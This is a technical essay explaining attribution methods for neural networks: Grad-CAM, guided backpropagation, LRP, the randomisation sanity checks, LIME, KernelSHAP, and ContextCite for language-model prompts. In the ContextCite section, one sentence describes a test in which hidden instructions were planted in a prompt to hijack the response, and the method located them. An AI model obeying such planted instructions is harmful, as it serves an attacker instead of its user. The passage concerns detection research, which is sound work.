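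When Selvaraju and colleagues removed the final ReLU, their error rate at drawing boxes around objects rose from 59.7% to 75.0%, because cells with negative totals often belong to other objects. Applying the guided rule during the backward pass lowered the error slightly, from 59.7% to 59.1%, but made the maps less class-specific. The localisation test could hardly detect this, since most of its images contain only one class.

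Grad-CAM divides up the class score exactly if a network averages each channel over its grid and feeds the averages into a single linear layer. The cells of the map (before the ReLU) then add up to the score, apart from any constant term, and Grad-CAM reduces to an earlier method called class activation mapping. In other networks the weights are only a linear approximation, so saturation can distort them. Averaging the derivatives also discards information about where they were large, so a cell can get credit because its channel is active there, even if the derivative at that cell is zero or negative.

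Grad-CAM has helped researchers find gender bias in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

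### Are these methods semantic?

Göpfert and colleagues call both guided backpropagation and LIME semantic. They apply the term to guided backpropagation because, they argue, a plain gradient carries back both positive and negative contributions, so it does not focus on the features a network learns in its inner layers. Selvaraju and colleagues use "semantic" to describe the last convolutional layers, whose units they believe respond to class-specific content.

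If "semantic" means that a map reflects the concepts behind a decision, the map should change with the class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for one class and the dog for the other, while guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for both. Selvaraju and colleagues also showed 43 online workers maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which one each map depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, which is worse than tossing a coin, and 53% with the deconvnet. Multiplying either map by Grad-CAM raised this to 61%. (For guided backpropagation, the product is called Guided Grad-CAM.)

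Grad-CAM's map for a class can look just as convincing when the network gives that class almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the cat-and-dog photograph until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%, but the Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still highlighted the animals. They present this as evidence of Grad-CAM's robustness.

The label fits LIME for a different reason, if it fits at all, since superpixels are larger than pixels but not inherently more meaningful.

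### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Guided backpropagation produces recognisable pictures even for untrained networks. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the method approximately reproduces the input image when the network's weights are random.

Their network has a layer of convolutional filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that outputs the class scores. All the weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. Take one patch of the image, $y$. A filter $w$ responds to it only if $w^T y > 0$, and the response enters the class score with a weight $v$. The guided map of the patch adds up $\max(0, v)\,w$ over the filters that respond. With many filters, the average contribution approaches

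$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,v)\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w^T y>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

The first factor is positive because the guided rule has removed every negative $v$. The second is a vector pointing along the patch, because all the filters that respond point to the same side as the patch and their components perpendicular to it cancel. Guided backpropagation therefore reproduces each patch, up to brightness, and the overlapping copies add up to roughly the original photograph. The result is the same for every class because $v$ has the same distribution for all of them.

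With the raw gradient, the first factor is the average of $v$, which is zero. The copies cancel and only noise remains.

The effect requires small filters. Roughly 1,000 filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where every unit takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse reconstruction than 64 convolutional filters.

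Trained filters are not random, so the proof does not apply to them directly. Nie and colleagues argue that with trained filters, guided backpropagation recovers the image except for patches that activate no filters, such as those without edges. To test this, they loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. Each further group of trained convolutional layers removed more of the background, but using trained rather than random weights in the final fully connected layers made almost no difference. When they altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", the raw-gradient map changed drastically, but the guided map hardly changed.

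Nie and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. The trained convolutional layers affect which parts of the photograph survive, and the network can only base its decision on what survives. But the map cannot show which of those parts favoured "Pomeranian" over "tennis ball". The eyes and muzzle look meaningful because they are in the photograph, so "semantic" is a poor description of the method and doesn't explain why it finds attacked regions better than raw gradients do. The reason may simply be that its maps are less noisy.

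### Backward passes that lose the later layers

Other methods with modified backward passes have a similar weakness. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions. A popular version, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that, under this rule, the explanation hardly depends on which class score it starts from.

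Under the $z^+$ rule, passing relevance back through a layer means multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. Consider layers of two units, all with the same matrix:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If all the relevance starts on the first unit, (1, 0) becomes (0.7, 0.3) after one layer, (0.61, 0.39) after two and (0.58, 0.42) after three. If it all starts on the second, (0, 1) becomes (0.4, 0.6), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.56, 0.44). After three layers, the two explanations are nearly the same.

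Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, $C = c\gamma^T$. For any starting vector $v$,

$$Cv = (\gamma^T v)\,c$$

The later layers can then change only the scale or sign of the map. Software usually normalises the scale away, so these layers, which separate one class from another, have almost no influence on the displayed map.

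To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random vectors backwards through VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and recorded how closely each pair aligned. For most of the modified methods, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99. DeepLIFT was an exception because its positive and negative scores can affect each other during the backward pass. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

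Sixt and colleagues' proof does not cover guided backpropagation, because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear. They refer to Nie and colleagues for an explanation of why it fails. Raw gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM avoid the problem of maps that fail to change between classes because they use true derivatives, and LIME avoids it because it has no backward pass. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because standard test photographs contain only one object.

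### The randomisation test

The best-known evidence against guided backpropagation is an experiment. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. They did this in three ways:

- **Cascading randomisation** replaces the weights of the top layer with random ones, then those of the next layer down, and so on to the bottom. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps.
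- **Independent randomisation** scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.
- **Label randomisation** trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels, until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images.

They used four measures to compare the maps from before and after. Two are rank correlations, one on signed values and one on magnitudes, which measure how similarly two maps order the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth measure compares the directions of edges.

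The maps from raw gradients and Grad-CAM changed under randomisation, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. On an X-ray from a bone-age dataset, the guided map from a trained network was almost indistinguishable from the map from a network with entirely random weights. After label randomisation, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues compare the method to an edge detector, which also produces plausible outlines but does not use a network.

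With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and magnitude-based measures stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The results differ because both methods multiply by the input, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image.

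The division into passes and failures is less clean than is often assumed. By SSIM, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation are both among the methods whose maps changed least. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the original code that kept guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomized. The corrected maps respond to the early layers but still not to the last one. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) nevertheless describes guided backpropagation as independent of the network's parameters. Sarpong and Commey more carefully attribute its failure to the modified backward rule, and they want researchers to report the choice of rule.

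### Objections to the test

Some of the original results depend on how researchers process the maps. Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the randomization check when the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, and Binder, Weber and colleagues repeat the point in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022).

Their own objection to the similarity measures is more serious. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

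$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method returned fresh random noise each time, the covariance would be about zero and so would the similarity. A method that ignores the network completely would therefore get close to the best possible score. Raw gradients benefit from this because they are noisy, so their low similarity is partly a result of the noise.

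Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should not change completely when a network's top layers are randomised. The lower layers stay intact, and if they do not respond to an area of lake or grass, no random layer above them can make the output depend on it. Strongly active units also tend to keep dominating. If one group of units has activations at least 10 times those of another group of the same size, they calculate that random weights have at most about a 3% chance of reversing the order of the two groups' contributions. Networks with skip connections can change even less. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so the map should have stayed similar too.

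This would help explain why guided backpropagation did better than raw gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the highlighted regions and measured the drop in the network's output. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether it changes the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Their reading of the mathematics seems right to me, but it does not make a method acceptable if its maps stay the same when the class changes.

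The outcome also depends on the task. In an ordinary photograph of one object, a map from almost any network may highlight that object because the image contains little else. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, both raw gradients and guided backpropagation passed the sanity check because they highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that results also vary with how researchers draw the random weights, although every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation.

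Researchers still use the test as evidence of faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascade to a new image classifier and takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. Low similarity shows that the map depends on the weights, but noise could also produce low similarity.

### Alignment with the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer one explanation for guided backpropagation, LRP and two related methods. All four drop some terms during the backward pass, and what remains points more closely in the direction of the layer's own activations. The *alignment* of a map $R$ with an image $x$ is their cosine similarity:

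$$\alpha(R,x) = \frac{\langle R, x\rangle}{\|R\|\,\|x\|}$$

Zheng and colleagues prove that, in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, all these methods approximately return the image. Their proof requires the filters to point in all directions equally, a weaker condition than the Gaussian weights Nie and colleagues assumed. A second theorem shows that better alignment at an inner layer improves alignment at the input, so the effect can build up through a deep network. Random weights do not interrupt this process, which would explain why scrambling the top layers changes so little.

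Zheng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on VGG-16. Random weights drawn evenly from a ring aligned about as well as Gaussian ones, while weights that favoured some directions aligned less well. Deleting most of the weights in the top layers damaged the maps far more than randomising them. Zheng and colleagues count this against the rank-1 explanation, which implies that no change to the top layers should matter. That is not quite fair, because the theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes some matrices with zero columns, which heavy deletion could produce. The evidence against Binder and colleagues' explanation is more direct. In the higher layers, starting the backward pass from only the weakest 10% of active units gave nearly the same map as starting from the strongest 10%.

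Zheng and colleagues propose reading these maps as pictures of the information that a network uses, not as importance scores. To test this, they fed guided maps back into an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network was more often correct on images where the map alone kept its decision close to the original, which suggests that the maps preserve something relevant to the decision. However, the theorems describe random networks better than trained ones. In the trained VGG-16, the weights met the conditions less well and the maps aligned less closely with the image. Even on this reading, a guided map shows what passed through the network, but not how much each part counted for or against a class.

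## LIME and KernelSHAP: fitting a simple model to masked copies of the input

LIME doesn't use a backward pass, so its explanations depend on how it divides and masks the image, and on whether a linear model can approximate the network's outputs. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear model but weights the masked copies differently.

### LIME for images, step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues originally greyed out the hidden superpixels and chose ten to display with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Later versions of the software work differently. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, analyse the default procedure:

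1. Divide the photograph into $d$ superpixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels that are close in both colour and position. It produced about 60 superpixels per image in their experiments.
2. Draw 1,000 random masks. Each mask $z_i$ is a list of $d$ zeros and ones, and a separate coin flip decides whether each superpixel stays visible (1) or not (0).
3. Turn each mask into an altered copy of the photograph by filling the hidden superpixels with their own mean colour. If pixel $u$ lies in superpixel $j$, has the value $\xi_u$ and would get the fill value $\bar\xi_u$, its value in copy $i$ is $x_{i,u} = z_{ij}\,\xi_u + (1 - z_{ij})\,\bar\xi_u$.
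4. Run the network on every copy and record its output $y_i$, the probability of the class.
5. Give each copy a weight that falls as more superpixels disappear. If copy $i$ has $s_i$ hidden superpixels, the weight is

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1 - \sqrt{1 - s_i/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $1 - \sqrt{1 - s_i/d}$ is the cosine distance between the mask and a mask of all ones. The *bandwidth* $\nu$ is 0.25 by default.

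6. Fit a linear model to the masks and outputs by weighted ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j} \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \|\beta\|^2$$

The default penalty, $\lambda = 1$, makes little difference with 1,000 copies and fewer than 100 superpixels.

7. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually the top five.

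Each query returns a probability for every class, so the same 1,000 outputs can be used to explain several classes. Ribeiro and colleagues show a photograph to which Google's Inception network assigns probabilities of 32% for "electric guitar", 24% for "acoustic guitar" and 21% for "Labrador". The explanation for "electric guitar" highlights the fretboard, which suggests why the network misclassified an acoustic guitar as an electric one.

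LIME is less local than its name suggests. With 60 superpixels, about 99% of the masks hide between 20 and 40 of them. A copy with 10% of its superpixels hidden would get a weight of 0.98, but coin flips almost never produce one. Half-hidden copies get a weight of 0.50, but they are so numerous that they determine the fit. The coefficients therefore describe how the network responds to photographs with about half their superpixels hidden. The original version also drew the number of visible superpixels at random, so some of its copies were much closer to the photograph.

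### What the coefficients measure

With enough queries, the coefficients settle on fixed values, for which Garreau and Mardaoui derive exact formulas. The simplest case is a bandwidth so large that all copies count equally:

$$\beta_j = 2\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid z_j = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\big]\Big)$$

A coefficient is thus twice the gap between the mean output with superpixel $j$ visible and the mean output over all copies. Suppose the network gives "Pomeranian" an average probability of 0.30 when the dog's face is visible and 0.06 when it is not. Each superpixel is visible in half the copies, so the overall mean is 0.18 and the face gets a coefficient of $2 \times (0.30 - 0.18) = 0.24$, which is also the difference between 0.30 and 0.06. LIME therefore measures the effect of removing a superpixel, averaged over masked copies. Hiding the face in the intact photograph could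 have a quite different effect.

Averaging over masks helps when the evidence is redundant. In the earlier saturating network, where either of two inputs is sufficient, derivatives and one-at-a-time removal both gave zero. With a baseline of 0, the network's average output over LIME's masks is 1 when the first input is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so each input gets a coefficient of 0.5.

Evidence that works only in combination is harder for LIME to capture. Garreau and Mardaoui study a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0, which is the right answer. Now suppose the shape extends over $p$ superpixels and the fill is black. The detector fires only when all $p$ are visible, which happens with probability $1/2^p$. If one of them is already visible,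 the probability is $1/2^{p-1}$. For a large bandwidth, each of them gets

$$\beta_j = 2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}} - \frac{1}{2^p}\right) = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

When Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on a handwritten digit with 1,000 queries, the coefficients came out close to these values. The ranking is correct, because only the relevant superpixels get credit and they share it equally. But the coefficients shrink quickly as the shape spans more superpixels. With ten, each gets about 0.002, and on average only one copy in 1,000 leaves the whole shape visible, so chance largely determines the result. The size of a coefficient also depends on where the segmentation cuts the shape. If a sliver of the shape falls in a second superpixel, the first one's coefficient halves, and the sliver gets as much credit as the rest of the shape.

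For a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_u \lambda_u x_u$, the coefficient at any bandwidth is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in superpixel $j$. This is gradient times input, measured from the fill colour and added up over the superpixel. (For smooth networks more generally, LIME's top superpixels overlap with those from Integrated Gradients summed over each superpixel.) The formula shows a blind spot in the default fill. If a model simply measures how yellow a photograph is on average, replacing a superpixel with its own mean colour leaves the output unchanged, so every coefficient is zero. A black fill would give nonzero coefficients. With the default fill, LIME may therefore not even register that colour matters to the model that calls sepia photographs "retro".

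### KernelSHAP

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply it to a network, one starts with everything hidden, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much each changes the output. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\Big[f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\Big]$$

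Here $S$ is a set of visible features that does not include $j$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that a linear regression on masks, like LIME's, produces exactly these values if there is no penalty and a mask with $|z|$ visible features has the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d - |z|)}$$

This version of the regression is called KernelSHAP. It gives infinite weight to the full mask and the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match the network on both. The scores therefore satisfy completeness, like those of Integrated Gradients but generally unlike LIME's, with the fully masked image as the baseline.

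KernelSHAP's weights make it rely more on images that are nearly intact or nearly blank, while LIME relies on those in between. With 60 superpixels, the masks that hide exactly one have about 15 times as much total weight in KernelSHAP as the masks that hide exactly 30, and so do the masks that leave exactly one visible.

With the shape detector, for example, the output changes only when the last of the $p$ superpixels appears. Each superpixel is equally likely to be last, so each has a Shapley value of $1/p$.

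| Superpixels the shape covers | LIME: each | LIME: total | KernelSHAP: each | KernelSHAP: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 |

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values because they are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They call LIME's weights heuristic and note that the resulting scores violate the first condition, the third or both. This is a good argument for KernelSHAP if the sizes of the scores matter, but a weaker one if the user only wants to know which superpixels rank highest.

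KernelSHAP also leaves open what it means to hide a feature. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partly hidden input as the average output over everything the hidden part might have contained, given what is visible. That average is hard to compute for photographs. If one assumes that features are independent and the model is linear, a single average value can replace the hidden part, which is essentially what LIME does with its fill colour. The exact regression also needs all $2^d$ masks, about $10^{18}$ for 60 superpixels, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of them and has sampling noise too.

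### The choice of superpixels

The segmentation determines what an explanation can highlight, and changing it can change the result a lot. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tested this on blood-smear images of 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly. They compared LIME's top superpixel with the area a person had marked as the malaria parasite. On a scale where 1 means identical areas, the overlap was 0.52 with the default quickshift settings, 0.89 with tuned settings, and 0.98 with a segmentation method called compact watershed. They tuned the methods to maximise this overlap, so the results show how much segmentation matters for localisation, but not that the network relied on the marked area.

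Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021), in *LIMEcraft*, note that automatic superpixels can merge different objects and that they work badly on noisy images, partly covered objects and patterns such as zebra stripes. Their tool lets users draw the regions, so a doctor could outline a skin lesion. Hand-drawn regions make the explanation easier to read, but make it harder to discover that the network relies on something the doctor did not think to outline.

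Scanned documents are difficult for LIME because quickshift and SLIC, another common segmentation method, divide an image into patches of similar colour rather than lines of text. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained ResNet-50 to sort documents into 16 types and then ran LIME repeatedly with different random masks. They measured the surrogate's fit, $R^2$, which is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs perfectly, and the rank correlation between runs.

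| Segmentation | Correlation between runs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Boxes around text | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes with a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The better results may be partly due to regions that match the structure of a document, which is the explanation Telnoff and colleagues give. But the number of regions seems to matter more for stability. A plain 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the text, gave the most stable results, and a surrogate with fewer coefficients needs fewer masked copies to estimate them.

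The text boxes were clearly better for finding a shortcut, the identification codes that reveal the type of many documents in this dataset. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues think that SLIC merged the codes with the background. Merging alone should not hide a code, though, because masking the larger superpixel also removes the code. Garreau and Mardaoui's result suggests that SLIC may instead have split the codes across several superpixels, which would reduce the coefficient of each.

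### Masked images and how to fill them

A photograph with half its patches missing is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so the network's response to it may have little to do with how it classifies real photographs. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) found that a classifier assigned about 20.5% of 100,000 grey-masked LIME copies to just three of its 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). In one example, greying out the background reduced the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still there. If nearly every copy gets a probability close to zero, the regression has little variation from which to estimate each patch's effect.

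A plain fill can also fail to remove the object. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the birds in 1,000 photographs with grey, and a classifier still named 13.3% of them correctly, perhaps because the silhouettes remained. That share fell to 8.9% when they replaced the grey using an *inpainter*, a generative network that fills a gap with plausible content. The inpainter also reduced LIME's error rate at locating objects slightly, from 28.05% to 26.55%.

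Inpainters have improved since then. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) combine LIME with a newer one, LaMa. In a photograph of a band-aid, LIME doesn't rank the band-aid first with any of eight fill colours, but it does with LaMa. They also measured how far the copies differ statistically from real photographs. The score, where lower is better, was 30.5 for the default mean-colour fill, 56.5 for Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter and 6.7 for LaMa.

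A good inpainter may restore the object it is supposed to remove. When a mask left a few edge pixels of some rose hips visible, LaMa used them to redraw the rose hips. Lindl and colleagues therefore extend each mask by a few pixels. Their method outperformed ordinary LIME on a measure that rewards small highlighted areas that the network still recognises when they are cropped out. But it took about 12 seconds per image instead of 4, and the advantage was measured on 100 images with one classifier.

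Agarwal and Nguyen found that inpainting made LIME's maps more consistent between runs, but Lindl and colleagues found that it made them less consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1, Lindl and colleagues measured agreement between runs at 0.89 for ordinary LIME, 0.85 with LaMa and 0.72 with the older inpainter. The results may differ because Agarwal and Nguyen compared inpainting with a grey fill, while Lindl and colleagues compared it with mean colours. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting adds variation because what fills a gap depends on which other superpixels are missing.

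### Variation between runs

LIME's map can change with the random seed even when the photograph, segmentation and fill stay the same, because each run draws new masks. More queries reduce this variation. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients converge, but the number of queries their guarantee requires grows with $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$. At the default bandwidth, the exponential alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$, so the bound is far too large to be a useful estimate of how many queries one needs in practice.

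A narrower bandwidth should make an explanation more local, but it can also make the explanation unstable or empty. When nearly all the weights are close to zero, very few copies influence the fit. *GLIME* (2023) reports that LIME was more stable without distance weights than with them, especially at bandwidths of 0.25 and 0.5. In *S-LIME* (2022), Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues show a tabular example in which every coefficient became zero at a bandwidth of 0.1.

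A reported bandwidth means little without the formula, because how narrow it is depends on the distance measure. With the cosine distance above and a bandwidth of 0.25, a half-hidden copy has a weight of 0.50. Some descriptions of LIME instead use $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the Euclidean distance between masks. A mask that hides 30 superpixels then has $D^2 = 30$, and its weight at $\sigma = 0.25$ is $e^{-480}$, which is effectively zero.

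*GLIME*, like Gaudel and colleagues, addresses the problem by drawing copies near the original instead of drawing distant ones and giving them low weights. For images, Gaudel and colleagues fade superpixels slightly towards black rather than switching them off, so some informative copies are always close to the photograph. *GLIME* gets stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples.

### Measuring how well the surrogate fits

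LIME produces coefficients whether or not a linear model is a reasonable description of the network. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the network is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggested estimating the fit from the altered copies and showing it to the user. The usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,(y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,(y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

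where $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's prediction for copy $i$ and $\bar y$ is the weighted mean of the network's outputs. An $R^2$ of 0 means that the surrogate does no better than predicting the same number for every copy.

LIME's fit on image networks is often mediocre. Gaudel and colleagues chose the bandwidth that maximised the average $R^2$ but still got only 0.50 to 0.58 with two standard networks on small images, which left about half of the variation in the networks' outputs unexplained. Fading the superpixels instead of switching them off raised $R^2$ to between 0.69 and 0.84 in three of the four cases and left it about the same in the fourth.

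Parts of an explanation can be right even when the surrogate fits poorly. For the shape detector, the best linear fit with equal weights has an $R^2$ of $p/(2^p - 1)$, which is 0.67 for two superpixels and only 0.16 for five. The surrogate still identifies exactly the right superpixels, but because it wrongly assumes that their effects add up, it cannot be used to predict what happens when several disappear together. In a real network, nobody knows whether the variation the surrogate misses comes from a harmless interaction like this one or from something that also distorts the ranking. Still, some evidence suggests that $R^2$ is a useful guide. On models whose important features were known, Gaudel and colleagues found that explanations recovered those features best at the bandwidth with the highest $R^2$.

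$R^2$ can overstate the surrogate's fit if it is calculated on the same copies the surrogate was fitted to. An unpenalised linear model with 300 coefficients, fitted to 1,000 copies, reaches an $R^2$ of about 0.3 on pure noise. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), which uses a tree-based surrogate instead of a linear one, compares the surrogate's predictions with the original model's on a generated set of altered inputs. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates the fit for each image and interprets the LIME map accordingly, which seems like the minimum for anyone publishing one. A high $R^2$ is evidence only about the masked copies, so it does not help if they are unlike real photographs.

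### Masking sentences in language models

The same approach can show which parts of a prompt led a language model to write something. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, treat each sentence of the supplied text as a feature and delete random subsets of sentences. The model does not write a new response each time. The method only measures how probable the original response $R$ would have been, given the question $Q$ and the remaining text:

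$$f(v) = p\big(R \mid \text{text that remains under mask } v,\ Q\big)$$

Deleting a sentence avoids the problem of choosing a fill colour, although the remaining text may no longer make sense.

ContextCite fits its surrogate to the logit of the probability, $g(v) = \log\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$, which has no upper or lower limit. The logit also suits a linear model for another reason. A long response has a very small probability, and for small probabilities the logit is nearly the same as the logarithm. If two sentences each make the response ten times as likely, their effects multiply in the probability but add up in the logit. The surrogate comes from the Lasso:

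$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(v_i) - b - w^\top v_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The method uses no distance weights, so it is close to LIME with an infinite bandwidth. The Lasso penalty sets most coefficients to zero, which assumes that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This lets the method use fewer queries than there are features. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 queries were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so the linear model fitted well.

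Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the log-probability of the response fell. They also deleted random subsets of sentences and checked whether the scores predicted which deletions would lower it most. On two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 queries matched or beat scores based on gradients, attention and text similarity. Both tests favour ContextCite over the gradient scores because they measure the effect of deletions, which it fits its surrogate to predict. In a more independent test, where hidden instructions were planted in the text to hijack the response, ContextCite ranked the planted instruction first more than 95% of the time.

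Later work applies the method to longer and messier inputs. *Tokengeist* (2026) tests ContextCite on conversations with AI agents. The median conversation in one dataset has 77 sentences, and each explanation uses 64 queries. With more coefficients than observations, many different linear models fit the data perfectly, and the Lasso picks a sparse one. That is fine if only a few sentences matter, but an agent's action may depend on many earlier steps. The method also needs 64 passes through the model, compared with one for attention-based scores. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) stays closer to LIME, using distance weights with a bandwidth of 0.25 and up to 1,000 masks for prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences.

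The main alternative is *leave-one-out*, which deletes sentences one at a time from the full text. This takes one query per sentence. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few queries are needed to provably approximate all of these effects if the model's behaviour is stable enough. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as another way to approximate leave-one-out, but ContextCite and leave-one-out can give different answers. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one changes little, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero. ContextCite sometimes deletes both, so it can detect that the response depends on the fact, although the Lasso may assign most of the credit to one of the two sentences.

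## Why the methods give different answers for the same decision

The earlier saturating network with two inputs, either of which is sufficient, is enough to separate most of the methods described so far. Its output is

$$f(a, b) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - a - b)$$

which equals $a + b$ until the sum reaches 1 and stays at 1 from there on. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 if either feature or both are present. The features are interchangeable, so each method gives both the same score, and it is enough to work out the score of $a$:

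- Raw gradient: the function is flat at (1, 1), so the derivative is 0, and so is gradient times input.
- Removing $a$ alone: $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1 - 1 = 0$.
- SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.5: the derivative is 1 at noisy copies whose sum is below 1 and 0 at all others, so the average derivative is the probability of a sum below 1. The sum has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. A value of 1 is therefore 1.41 standard deviations below the mean, which gives a probability of about 0.08.
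- Integrated Gradients: the points on the path are $(\alpha, \alpha)$, with a sum of $2\alpha$, so the function levels off halfway. The average derivative is 0.5, and the distance is 1, which gives 0.5.
- LIME with a large bandwidth: over the four masks, the average output is 1 when $a$ is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden, a difference of 0.5.
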